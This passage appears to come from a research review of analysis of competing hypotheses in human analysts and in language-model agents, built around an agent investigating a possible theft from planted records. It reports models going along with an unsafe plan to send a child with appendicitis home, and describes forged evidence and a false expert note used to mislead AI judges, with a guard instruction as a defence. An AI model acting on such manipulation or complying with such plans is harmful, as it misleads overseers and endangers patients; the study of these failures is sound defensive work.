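ACH also treats related items as separate. The matrix counts the ticket, the job name and the chat message as three inconsistencies with an ordinary intruder, even though one person could have written them all. Karvetski and Mandel cite an earlier experiment they ran with Irwin, in which people using ACH tended to rate two perfectly correlated clues as if they were independent. Making the overlap more obvious strengthened this tendency.

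Finally, instructions for ACH do not define "consistent". One analyst may ask how probable the ticket would be if there had been a theft, while another asks how probable a theft is given the ticket. These probabilities can be very different.

### A randomised trial with 50 analysts

Two papers report a trial with 50 British intelligence analysts. Mandel and colleagues examined the probabilities the analysts gave, while Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, examined the analysts' written working. Half the analysts, chosen at random, had half a day's training in ACH and then had to use it. The others worked however they liked and were trained after the experiment.

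The analysts had to decide which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew that the Acanda made up 5% of the population, the Bango 20%, the Conda 30% and the Dengo 45%. They also had 12 facts about the man, such as his languages and whether he had a job, and knew how common each characteristic was in each tribe. If the facts are independent within each tribe, Bayes' rule gives a 46% probability that he was Conda, 31% Dengo, 15% Bango and 8% Acanda.

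| Measure | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the four probabilities | 26 points | 21 points |
| Average total of the four probabilities (should be 100%) | 177% | 154% |
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Took account of the tribes' population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Tested how far the conclusion depended on assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Correlation between rated and actual usefulness of the facts | 0.68 | 0.17 |

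ACH did not improve accuracy. The group without it did better on the measures in the first two rows, but the differences could be due to chance (p = 0.14 and 0.13), so the trial is only weak evidence that ACH does harm. Both groups did poorly. For comparison, random numbers would have produced an average error of 33 points.

The groups differ significantly on the measures in the last three rows. People who used ACH were much better at recognising which facts were useful, and far more of them tested their assumptions. But they usually ignored the population shares, which matter a great deal in this task. The 12 facts alone slightly favour the Acanda over the Conda, but the Acanda are the least likely tribe overall because they have so few members.

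The two groups worked more alike than their training would suggest. Of the 25 analysts without ACH, 20 reorganised the information themselves. Sixteen drew a matrix, 14 of them with the same layout as Heuer's, and four made a list. In the ACH group, only five followed the instruction to rely solely on inconsistent evidence, while 19 counted consistent evidence as well. The trial therefore measured the effect of ACH training more than the effect of following ACH exactly.

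The trial also excluded deception, the problem that matters most for this report. The analysts read in their instructions that the man had taken a truth serum, so they had no reason to suspect him of deceiving them.

### Evidence of uncertain reliability

Karvetski and Mandel tested ACH with less trustworthy evidence. They recruited 227 Canadian graduates online to judge whether suspects in six graffiti cases were gang members or street artists. Each case had a background check, which found one answer "likely" or "highly likely", and claims from two informants. Each claim came with a police-style rating, which in these cases ranged from "completely reliable" to "reliability cannot be judged". Participants first said what probability each of these phrases meant to them, so the researchers could calculate what each person should have concluded.

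ACH did not bring people's answers closer to those calculations. Both groups changed their minds too little. Their answers, rescaled to total 100%, were on average 13 points from an even split, while their own ratings implied 33. Participants using ACH were also slightly less consistent when judging pairs of mirror-image cases, though this difference was borderline (p = 0.05). The cases had no correct answers, so the experiment measured consistency, not accuracy.

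Its most relevant finding is that when participants using ACH had rated a source as no better than a coin toss, its claims still had about 30% of the effect of claims from a perfectly reliable source, so three worthless informants could roughly cancel out one good one. An investigator who had judged the maintenance ticket worthless as evidence might similarly still count it. The researchers did not measure this in the other group, so ACH may not have caused the problem.

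### Early beliefs and the layout of the matrix

ACH is supposed to reduce confirmation bias, and several trials tested directly whether it does. In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (2004, republished in 2008 under Lehner's name), Cheikes, Brown and colleagues gave 24 people 60 pieces of evidence about the 1989 explosion on the battleship USS *Iowa*. The three possible causes were a loading error, friction and sabotage by a gun captain. The first two rounds of evidence favoured the loading error and sabotage, and the last two rounds contained more evidence against those two causes than against friction.

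People in both groups still had the most confidence in the loading error at the end. They also gave more weight to evidence for explanations they already favoured. Among participants with no experience as analysts, the correlation between prior confidence and later evidence ratings was 0.19 with ACH and 0.77 without it. Among experienced analysts, ACH made no significant difference. These subgroups had only five to seven people each. The ACH group rated each item of evidence as they read it, while the others rated all the evidence at the end, so the timing could have affected the comparison.

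ACH also affected how people interpreted evidence that the researchers considered neutral. When people without ACH read meaning into it, they usually took it as support for a hypothesis (61 of 78 cases). People using ACH who did so were about as likely to count it against a hypothesis as for one.

Karvetski and Mandel also cite an experiment by Whitesmith (2019) that used a scenario based on the intelligence about Iraqi weapons to test the version of ACH taught to British intelligence staff. ACH did not significantly reduce confirmation bias or the effect of the order in which participants read the evidence. The possibility of deception or dishonesty influenced participants' judgments of credibility most. People can evidently take deception into account without ACH, at least when a scenario makes it easy to suspect.

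*Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024) summarises a trial in which 191 law students investigated a suspect. One group learned ACH, while the other received only information about cognitive bias. Both groups asked more questions that could clear the suspect than questions that could incriminate him, and their ratings of his guilt did not differ. Only about a third of the ACH group used the matrix. Neither group questioned one-sidedly, so the trial could not show much reduction in one-sided questioning.

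In their first study, Dhami and colleagues tested the layout of the matrix on its own. They gave 161 university students and staff two hypotheses and 12 items of evidence, already labelled as consistent or inconsistent with each hypothesis. Some saw Heuer's layout, some saw the hypotheses in rows and the evidence in columns, and some read a paragraph for each hypothesis. In one task, counting only supporting evidence led to a different answer than considering the opposing evidence. Most people with the hypotheses in rows chose the answer that came from considering the opposing evidence, but most people with Heuer's layout or the paragraphs chose the one that came from counting only supporting evidence.

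The researchers suggest that people find it easier to read all the evidence about one hypothesis along a row. That is plausible, but the result comes from a single task, and the participants were mostly students with an average age of 20. About three quarters of people in every group responded to changes in the credibility of the evidence, regardless of the layout. Listing the hypotheses in rows might therefore reduce one-sided counting without making people more suspicious of a forged ticket.

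Mandel or Dhami co-wrote several of these studies, so the studies are not fully independent. But other teams also found little or no benefit in the law students' trial and in the experiments by Cheikes and colleagues and by Whitesmith.

### Replies from defenders

Some of the objections apply more to later versions of ACH than to Heuer's chapter. Heuer calls the count only a rough ranking and tells analysts not to let the matrix dictate their conclusion. He also suggests replacing the plus and minus signs with the probability of seeing each item if the hypothesis were true. An analyst who multiplied these probabilities together, and by the hypothesis's starting probability, would be using Bayes' rule, provided the items were independent. But Heuer does not explain how to combine the probabilities, and common versions of ACH leave out the option of using them.

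In the tribe trial, Mandel and colleagues found that people ranked the hypotheses about equally poorly with and without ACH. The average correlation with the correct ranking was 0.29 with ACH and 0.24 without it. They checked the rankings because another defence of ACH is that it is for ranking hypotheses, not for assigning probabilities.

Defenders can also object that the trials were artificial, since analysts rarely receive exact figures and a complete list of hypotheses. Mandel and colleagues reply that they see no reason for ACH to work better on harder problems when it did not help with an easy one. This is a fair reply about weighing evidence, but it does not address ACH's first step, listing the hypotheses. The trials supplied those, so they could not show whether ACH helps people think of a hypothesis they would otherwise have missed. In the finance case, the outcome depends mainly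 on whether the investigator considers that records may have been planted.

Mandel and colleagues point out that agencies, which sometimes defend ACH as better than doing nothing, could instead combine several analysts' judgments. When the researchers adjusted each person's probabilities to total 100% and averaged those of all 50 analysts, the average error fell from 23 points to 9. But averaging, like majority voting, cannot correct a mistake that every analyst makes.

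These results do least to challenge the argument that ACH is valuable because it leaves a written record. Heuer argues that colleagues who disagree can use the matrix to find exactly where they differ. In the finance case, a supervisor could see straight away that the matrix had no column for planted records, an omission that is harder to notice in a fluent report. But a matrix does not always reflect the reasoning behind a verdict. In the tribe trial, nine of the 25 analysts using ACH reached final conclusions that did not match their own matrices. None of these trials tested whether a reviewer would catch more mistakes with the matrix than without it.

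## Asking models for alternative explanations

In the trial with British analysts, ACH took half a day to teach, but an operator can ask a model to consider other explanations by adding one sentence to its prompt. Researchers have tried four designs, often in combination. The table applies each to the finance case, using the earlier matrix of five pieces of evidence and four explanations.

| Design | In the finance case | Extra cost |
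|---|---|---|
| Instruction to consider the opposite | The prompt tells the agent to look for evidence that this was not a backup | One sentence, plus any extra reading |
| Required list of explanations | The agent names several explanations before judging any of them | A longer answer and often more searches |
| Separate scoring | One call to the model for each pairing of a record with an explanation | 20 calls |
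| Opposing model | A second model, or a second call to the same one, argues for theft | At least one more call per verdict |

None of the tests below used planted records in a security investigation, so they are indirect evidence about the finance case.

### Instructions to test the opposite

Jhaveri and colleagues took two instructions that psychologists had developed for people and tried them on models in the game of proposing sets of three numbers to discover a hidden rule. "Think in opposites" is an instruction to pick one property of the last test and reverse it. After testing 2, 4, 4, the model might switch to odd numbers and try 3, 5, 5. That test would have exposed the wrong guess in the sample game described earlier. The "dual goal" prompt gives the model two rules to find, DAX and MED, where MED covers every set that DAX excludes. The feedback is "DAX" or "MED" instead of yes or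 no.

| Share of games solved, average | Standard prompt | Think in opposites | Dual goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models with reasoning | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Five models without reasoning | 19% | 25% | 13% |

The paper's main result, a rise from 42% to 56%, applies only to the models with reasoning. In the five reasoning models with published token counts, thinking in opposites lengthened each turn by about 17%, and the dual goal lengthened it by about 38%.

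An increase in tests that contradict the model's hypothesis may not explain the whole gain from the opposites prompt. QwQ-32B solved 59% of games with the prompt and 50% without it, but its ratio of contradicting to fitting tests hardly changed (0.37 against 0.36). Its gain is about seven games out of 80, so it could also be due to chance.

The opposites prompt also helped reasoning models in the blicket game, raising their average success from 52% to 62%. More than half of that gain came from one model, Qwen3-32B, which went from 57% to 86%. Models without reasoning did not improve on average.

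In both games, every test returns a true answer. But an agent that searches records for signs of theft gets whatever the thief left in them, so even a well-chosen search can return a false result.

### Why reading more contrary evidence can lower accuracy

Xiao and Yu also tested two instructions on agents that had received a wrong suggestion from the user. One was to search for evidence against the agent's leading hypothesis, and the other was to open at least one source for each candidate the agent had seen. The table shows changes in percentage points. "Opened" means that the agent opened at least one document supporting the correct person.

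| Model | Accuracy lost to the wrong suggestion | Seek contrary evidence: opened | Seek contrary evidence: accuracy | Read both sides: opened | Read both sides: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | +39.5 | +40.0 | +21.0 | +21.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | +34.0 | +30.0 | +20.0 | +16.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | +22.5 | +23.0 | +4.0 | +1.5 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | +1.5 | +30.1 | +0.5 | +11.2 |
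| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | +7.0 | −10.5 | +4.0 | −12.5 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | None detected | +0.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |

The instruction to seek contrary evidence worked well for the two GPT models and Qwen3-Next, whose errors came mainly from not finding or opening the right documents. MiniMax's problem was how it weighed what it read, which reading more doesn't fix. Even without the instruction, it opened a document for the correct person in 67.5% of trials, but it often gave the suggested answer anyway.

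That explains why MiniMax did not improve, but not why it got worse. The instruction may also undermine correct beliefs. An agent that leans towards the correct person and then looks for evidence against that choice can find three documents that name somebody else. To choose well, it has to recognise that these were written later and deserve less weight than the first-hand records, and neither instruction mentions this. Xiao and Yu did not establish the cause, and they describe these tests as exploratory.

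GLM-5's accuracy rose even though its reading barely changed, and the gain was larger than the amount the wrong suggestion had lowered it. GLM-5 had declined to choose in 22% of trials with the wrong suggestion, so the instruction may have made it more willing to choose an answer as well as less deferential.

Xiao and Yu tested the instructions only when the user's suggestion was wrong. Correct suggestions had raised accuracy by up to 30.5 points, and an agent that looks for evidence against them might lose some of that benefit.

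Asking a model to consider the other side has little effect in some tasks. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) compared many prompts on questions about future events. Asking for a list of pros and cons improved the Brier score, a measure of squared error in probabilities, by 0.009 over a control prompt. Asking for a "premortem", in which the forecaster imagines having been wrong and asks why, improved it by 0.008. Neither difference was significant.

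### Training a model to test the opposite

If models learned in training to consider alternative explanations, operators would not have to add an instruction to every prompt. Jhaveri and colleagues collected 72,000 turns in which a model given the opposites prompt chose a test, then trained models to produce the same turns from the standard prompt. Models trained on their own turns did about as well without the instruction as they had with it. Qwen3-8B gained most when trained on turns from the larger Qwen3-32B, almost tripling its success rate.

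The trained models also improved in the blicket game, which they had not practised, though an opposites prompt written for that game helped more. On mathematics problems, the researchers told each model when its answer was wrong and allowed five more attempts. Qwen3-8B eventually solved 33% of the problems in one competition set before training and 60% after. Qwen3-32B rose from 73% to 80%, which could be chance.

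Part of the transfer may come from learning to reason for longer. Qwen3-8B wrote about 1,700 tokens per turn under the opposites prompt and 1,100 under the standard one, so training on the examples taught longer reasoning as well as how to choose tests. The mathematics result also depended on someone telling the model about the error, and an agent that wrongly dismisses a theft usually isn't told.

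### Longer lists of explanations

GX-Chen and colleagues made a model list explanations before it experimented in the blicket game. Their method works as follows:

1. The model writes possible rules as short computer programs, such as "the light comes on if objects 0 and 7 are both on the machine".
2. Software rejects duplicates and gives every remaining rule the same weight.
3. The model chooses an action to eliminate as many rules as possible.
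4. Software runs each rule on the new observation and deletes those that predicted the wrong result.
5. The process repeats with the rules that remain.

The equal weights counteract the model's bias toward the familiar rule that any one blicket is enough. As the initial list grew from 16 to 96 distinct rules, agents explored better and answered more questions correctly. They no longer did worse when all the blickets had to be present.

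This is strong evidence that a wider list of explanations can correct a skewed starting belief, but the game suits the method unusually well. Each rule makes an exact prediction, so software can rule it out without relying on the model's judgment, whereas a maintenance ticket can't rule out theft in this way.

Equal weights were also appropriate because neither type of rule was more common in the game. In the alerts used by Tsegai and colleagues, odds of 4.5 to 1 imply an 82% probability of a harmless explanation. An agent that gave equal weight to a backup and three kinds of theft would instead start with a 25% probability of a backup. After a ticket that favored a backup with a likelihood ratio of 2.5, it would report about 45% instead of 92%. Splitting theft into more kinds would lower the figure further, although nothing about the case had changed.

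A longer list of possible explanations does not guarantee a better choice among them. *LLM-as-an-Investigator* (Marozzo and Liò, 2026) tested several methods on 100 mechanical, electrical and hydraulic faults from online forums. Gemini 3.8 Flash named one cause for each fault, and a grader scored from 0 to 100 how close that cause was to the solution reported in the forum. Some methods let the model ask a simulated user about the problem before naming a cause.

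With Tree of Thoughts, which explores and prunes many lines of reasoning, the model recorded an average of 21 possible causes and scored 61.5. When it answered directly, without asking questions, it recorded 4.3 causes and scored 67.3. The best cause on each Tree of Thoughts list would have scored 84.0 on average. So the model often listed a better explanation than the one it chose, though the user may sometimes not have supplied the information needed to tell them apart.

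### Optional analytic techniques in HypoArena

In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on HypoArena, a benchmark of 988 cases built from research papers, financial filings and reports on software failures and accidents, with the conclusions removed. Each model proposed hypotheses and supporting evidence, once directly and once with a choice of 12 structured techniques, including analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). Another model compared pairs of answers, and the researchers turned the results into ratings that spanned about 340 points.

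- **Helped most:** Kimi K2.5 gained 88 points, GPT-5.4 mini 27 and GLM-5.1 19.
- **Little change:** Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and MiniMax M2.7 each gained fewer than 10 points, while Qwen 3.6 Max and MiniMax M2.5 lost fewer than 10.
- **Harmed most:** Claude Opus 4.6 lost 58 points, DeepSeek V4 Pro 44, DeepSeek V4 Flash 39 and Gemini 3 Flash 28.

The effect depended more on the kind of case than on how good a model was to begin with, which made no clear difference. Between 10 and 12 of the 15 models improved in finance, software failures and accident investigations, where they could submit several hypotheses, but only 2 to 5 improved in biomedicine, machine learning and social science, where they submitted one. Structured techniques may help more when models can give more than one answer, although the subjects differ in other ways too.

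Some models explored several explanations in their working but submitted only a few. Zhong and colleagues call this "candidate compression" and suggest it as one reason the techniques sometimes did harm. A supervisor who reads only the final report would not learn about the discarded explanations.

HypoArena is the closest test of analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) in models, but the models chose freely among the techniques, so the results cannot isolate the effect of ACH. The ratings measure whether hypotheses are well supported, distinct and useful, not whether verdicts are correct. No published experiment appears to have compared ACH with a plain prompt on planted evidence.

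### Scoring each answer and challenging the favourite

Marozzo and Liò built a system with three parts, each a separate call to the same model. The first interviews the user and forms a diagnosis. The second keeps a list of possible causes and updates their weights after each informative answer. The third, a critic, looks for an observation that would count against the leading cause and asks the user about it.

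In one of the paper's examples, a water pump sometimes fails to start, and an obstruction is the leading explanation. The critic points out that normal water flow once the pump is running would count against a lasting obstruction, so the system asks the user about the flow. If the user doesn't know, the weights stay the same.

The system scored 79.2 on the 100 faults, compared with 72.8 for the same model when it reasoned and asked questions without this structure. The 95% confidence intervals overlap (72.7 to 83.7 and 66.8 to 79.8), so the size of the advantage is uncertain. The system had a similar lead with two other underlying models. It also asked more questions, 5.2 per case compared with 3.7, and its extra calls used more computation. Ten people who tried both versions preferred the full system overall but rated it slightly worse for speed.

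To find out which parts mattered, Marozzo and Liò removed them one at a time.

| Part removed | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 79.2 |
| Updating weights after each answer | 78.5 |
| Adding causes suggested by new answers | 76.5 |
| Final comparison of competing diagnoses | 76.0 |
| Follow-up questions | 75.0 |
| Critic | 74.0 |
| The whole structured investigation | 72.8 |

Updating the weights, the part closest to ACH's matrix, contributed least. The critic contributed much more, apparently because it led to useful questions. This is only weak evidence against scoring, because small differences between rows could be due to chance and the weights did not directly decide the final answer.

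The update rule would also handle planted records badly. It lets one answer at most double the weight of one cause relative to another. This would limit the damage from a single forged record, but it would also limit the effect of a manager's confirmation, which had a likelihood ratio of 40 in the earlier example. Three matching records could still multiply the odds by 8, although they justified a factor of only 1.7 in that example.

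In ten cases, the researchers added a plausible but wrong guess by the user. The average score fell from 80.0 to 76.0, and the system adopted the wrong guess twice. The researchers did not run the simpler methods on these inputs, so the test cannot show that the system resists suggestion better than a plain prompt. The system treats a user's guess as something to investigate, but it has no similar rule for a false observation.

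The security system that Tsegai and colleagues built also included a critic, but its stricter standard for dismissing alerts may partly explain its low miss rate.

### Prompts that make a model more cautious

Some researchers ask models to be cautious instead of asking for another explanation. Handler and colleagues told medical models to abstain when uncertain, ask for missing information, refer urgent cases and refuse unsafe requests. On exam questions with the correct option removed, the models chose an answer about 48% of the time, down from about 70%. The averages were almost the same on a second set of exam questions.

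The effect varied widely between models. Grok 3's rate fell from 75% to 29%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell only from 55% to 48%. Grok 3 also became less accurate on questions that did have a correct option, while the other four models lost an average of one percentage point. Premature closure fell by 4 to 8 points on realistic health questions and by 9 to 20 points on queries written to provoke unsafe answers, but every model still failed on more than half of those queries.

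One of these queries described a five-year-old with clear signs of appendicitis, and the user asked for notes sending the child home with antibiotics. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 went along with the plan under both prompts, sometimes while naming appendicitis as the leading diagnosis.

Brown and colleagues tried four ways to protect Sonnet 4.6 from the false note claiming that an expert had already reached the opposite verdict:

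- **Guard instruction:** one line that warns the judge that earlier reviews may be unreliable and tells it to rely on the evidence.
- **Evidence checklist:** the judge must cite a specific observation for each requirement of the task.
- **Learned guidance:** a short set of habits drawn from the judge's earlier runs, such as checking claims instead of trusting them.
- **Review of failures:** a second call, without tools, overturns a "fail" verdict that cites no specific failure.

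The last column of the table estimates accuracy if the judge starts with 75 right verdicts out of 100, which is close to Sonnet 4.6's actual rate. With the guard instruction, for example, the note changes 5% of the 75 right verdicts to wrong ones and corrects 12% of the 25 wrong ones.

| Protection | Right verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected | Right out of 100 after the note |
|---|---|---|---|
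| None | 18% | 30% | 69 |
| Guard instruction | 5% | 12% | 74 |
| Evidence checklist | 16% | 19% | 68 |
| Learned guidance | 8% | 13% | 72 |
| Review of failures | 16% | 29% | 70 |

(The rates without protection differ from the 11% and 33% in the main experiment, so the estimates are rough.)

The guard instruction did best overall, even though it discarded more than half of the helpful corrections. Only about a third of helpful corrections came from better investigation, so many of the lost ones were cases where deferring happened to give the right answer. The evidence checklist prevented few harmful changes and lost many helpful ones, so the judge was slightly less accurate than with no protection.

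Brown and colleagues knew what kind of note they were guarding against when they wrote the guard instruction. In the finance case, it might protect an agent from a ticket that says a specialist has already cleared the transfer, but an ordinary ticket about a backup contains no earlier verdict for the agent to distrust. The review of failures would not help, because it checks only "fail" verdicts and a thief wants a "pass", so a security version would have to review dismissals.

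### How the methods fail, and controls that would detect it

A model can list theft as a possible explanation and still reach the verdict it would have reached without the list. To detect this, researchers can build a matched case in which theft did occur and include decisive evidence of it. If the model finds the account history showing a stolen password and still reports a backup, listing theft did not influence its verdict. Researchers also need a control prompt that produces equally long reasoning without alternatives, because reasoning length alone can change accuracy.

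When a model gives both the matrix of scores and the verdict in one response, it can settle on an explanation first, such as a backup, and then mark ambiguous records as consistent with it. Brown and colleagues measured a similar effect, in which a confident note made a judge mark more kinds of error as present in an unchanged record. A good control is to keep the evidence fixed, suggest a different explanation in each run and check whether the scores change. In another version, each call scores one record against one explanation without seeing the verdict or the other scores, and ordinary software adds up the results.

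Every method in this section can fail if nobody considers that the records may be false. *Analytic Abduction* (2026) explains that adversaries make this failure more likely because they choose what an analyst will observe and can imitate the pattern that a different cause would produce. *Review of human decision-making during computer security incident analysis* (2019) describes Heuer's methods, which include asking whether someone planted the evidence, as clearly relevant to incident investigation.

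Some safeguards could even keep this hypothesis off the list. The system built by Marozzo and Liò adds a new cause only if it can cite an answer that supports it. That rule is sensible for water pumps, but a skilled thief leaves little direct evidence of planting, so an agent with the same rule might never add the hypothesis. Researchers can test for the omission by adding the hypothesis themselves. If the verdict then changes, the missing hypothesis caused the error. If the agent still reports a backup after reading records that expose the forgery, it is weighing the evidence poorly.

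A prompt that makes an agent doubt forged tickets may make it doubt genuine ones just as much. Wan and colleagues tested warnings about deceptive intent only on false claims, so their results don't show whether the warnings also make models doubt true ones. The control is to run every case with genuine records as well and count how many real backups the agent escalates.

Whether extra suspicion is worthwhile depends on how common thefts are. Suppose a prompt cuts the share of thefts that an agent dismisses from 40% to 20% but raises the share of harmless alerts it escalates from 10% to 35%. Suppose also, as before, that a missed theft is twenty times as bad as a needless escalation.

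| Thefts per 1,000 alerts | Thefts no longer missed | Benefit, in needless escalations | Extra needless escalations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 182 | 36 | 728 | 205 |
| 10 | 2 | 40 | 248 |

In the first row, which uses the odds of 4.5 to 1 from the earlier example, the prompt is clearly worth using. If only 1% of alerts are thefts, the same prompt does more harm than good. Testing the prompt only on thefts would make it look worth using in both cases.
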